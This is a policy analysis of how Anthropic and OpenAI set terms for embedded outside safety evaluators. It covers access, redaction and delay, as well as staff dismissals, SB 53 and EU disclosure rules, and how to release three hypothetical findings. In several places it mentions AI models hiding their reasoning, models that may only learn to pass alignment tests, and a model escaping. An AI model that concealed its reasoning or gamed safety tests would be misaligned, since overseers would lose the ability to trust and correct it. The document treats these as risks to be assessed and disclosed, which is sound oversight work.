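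Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Within three days, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

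The terms that came out of this differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, with their raw reasoning and selected tests |
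| What the company can cut | Material in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about cuts | That it thinks they go too far, without revealing what they were | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
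| Delay | No waiting period announced | Time for OpenAI to fix problems first | Time for OpenAI to fix problems first |

The METR entries come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and from Clubic. The Transluce entries come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the Apollo entries come from Apollo's own statement in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the delay is one of the principles OpenAI set out in September for all its assessors.

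Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. But METR's team can't discuss the work even with other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic. This limits leaks, but it also repeats the isolation that made METR's earlier questionnaire so difficult. Newer evaluators get much less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

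We don't yet know how narrow the cuts will be in practice. So far METR has published under the wider rule that lets Anthropic redact any non-public information. Under that rule, METR could still say in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it agreed catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned of the disagreement about the threshold even though it couldn't see all the evidence.

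METR also attaches a short statement to its reports about whether the redactions mattered. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that no redactions had been important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. Any lab that edits an outside report should accept such a statement, because it doesn't burden the lab or reveal its secrets, and it lets readers decide how far to trust the rest of the report.

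OpenAI's programme looks weaker mainly because it restricts which employees assessors can talk to. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack channels. She thought interviews matter because employees show evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

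Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in August. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for it in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, and the right to report a refusal makes it much less bad than a plain ban.

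Transluce's rule about internal models is harder to excuse, because a lab's strongest models are usually unreleased. Under this rule, if Transluce found that a training step made an internal model hide its reasoning, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee, which gets the full report, but not the public or other labs using the same step. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

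METR's separate work at OpenAI is more promising. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

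Limited time also restricts what outside researchers can do. According to Mother Jones, the three who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site in total. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which one of them said were often wrong or overconfident. Four months inside the company should produce better results, even with the restrictions.

A more basic objection to both companies' programmes comes from Cotra (2026), who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing makes sense when there are settled standards to audit against, and there are none for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. If the experts have to rely on judgement, nobody can check a trusted evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence. This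 seems right, so assessors are a poor replacement for publishing results like finding B. They work better for information the lab has a real reason to withhold, such as the details of finding A.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before announcing its assessors, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

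The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can have a good reason to speak to an evaluator and still send it something the contract didn't cover. Whatever happened, the remaining staff now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, and that at least one of them connects his dismissal with an evaluator. They will hesitate to approach Apollo, particularly when Apollo has to tell OpenAI about it.

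A lab could reduce this effect with written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and a promise to correct good-faith mistakes before resorting to dismissal. An independent person could review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator. The board committee that receives Transluce's uncut report would be well suited to oversee these reviews.

### What the law makes labs disclose

Labs have to release some things whether or not their own review agrees. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

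- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and explain any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies may cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must say what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years.

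SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who takes a concern to METR has less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general. This matters a good deal after the October dismissals.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories keep records on a model's architecture, training process and computing power, which the EU's AI Office can request. For the most capable models, they also send the office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They must tell it about serious incidents too, within two days in the worst cases. Companies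 publish less than they give the office. The AI Act requires a public summary of the training data, and the code commits signatories to publishing shortened versions of the safety documents where these are needed to assess or reduce risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Neither law requires a lab to publish finding A. A European regulator could ask how a lab trained a model and how much computing power it used, but would have to keep trade secrets confidential. Finding B might appear in a risk summary if the lab relies on readable reasoning to argue that its model is safe, but one vague sentence could satisfy the rule. Finding C probably falls outside both laws' incident reporting, since nobody has been hurt and no model has escaped. For all three findings, the law sets a minimum for what labs must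 tell regulators about risk, and the lab still decides nearly everything about releasing the research.

### A form of release for each finding

The three findings need different forms of release, and each choice depends on a fact that could change. While the lab writes up finding B, it can warn the other members of the Frontier Model Forum.

| Finding | Defensible form of release | Fact that would change the choice |
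|---|---|---|
| A: a training method that halves the computing power needed | Announce the saving now and let an embedded assessor check it. Publish the idea after about six months, with a written reason for any extension, and leave the exact settings out | Rivals already have the method, in which case the lab should publish at once. Or the lab has a long lead and a binding commitment to spend it on safety, in which case it should wait longer |
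| B: evidence that a common training step makes models hide their reasoning | Publish the measurement, the test and the name of the step once several pairs of training runs agree. Keep back the lab's own settings and some test questions | The effect disappears when the lab repeats the runs. Or the step turns out to be the lab's own secret and not common practice, in which case it should publish the test and show the step to assessors |
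| C: a weakness in internet cryptography | Tell governments and the makers of the affected software, including those abroad, and say publicly what to replace. Withhold the method and review that decision every three months | Someone is already using the attack, in which case defenders need the details immediately. Or most systems have moved to new algorithms, in which case the lab should publish the method in full |
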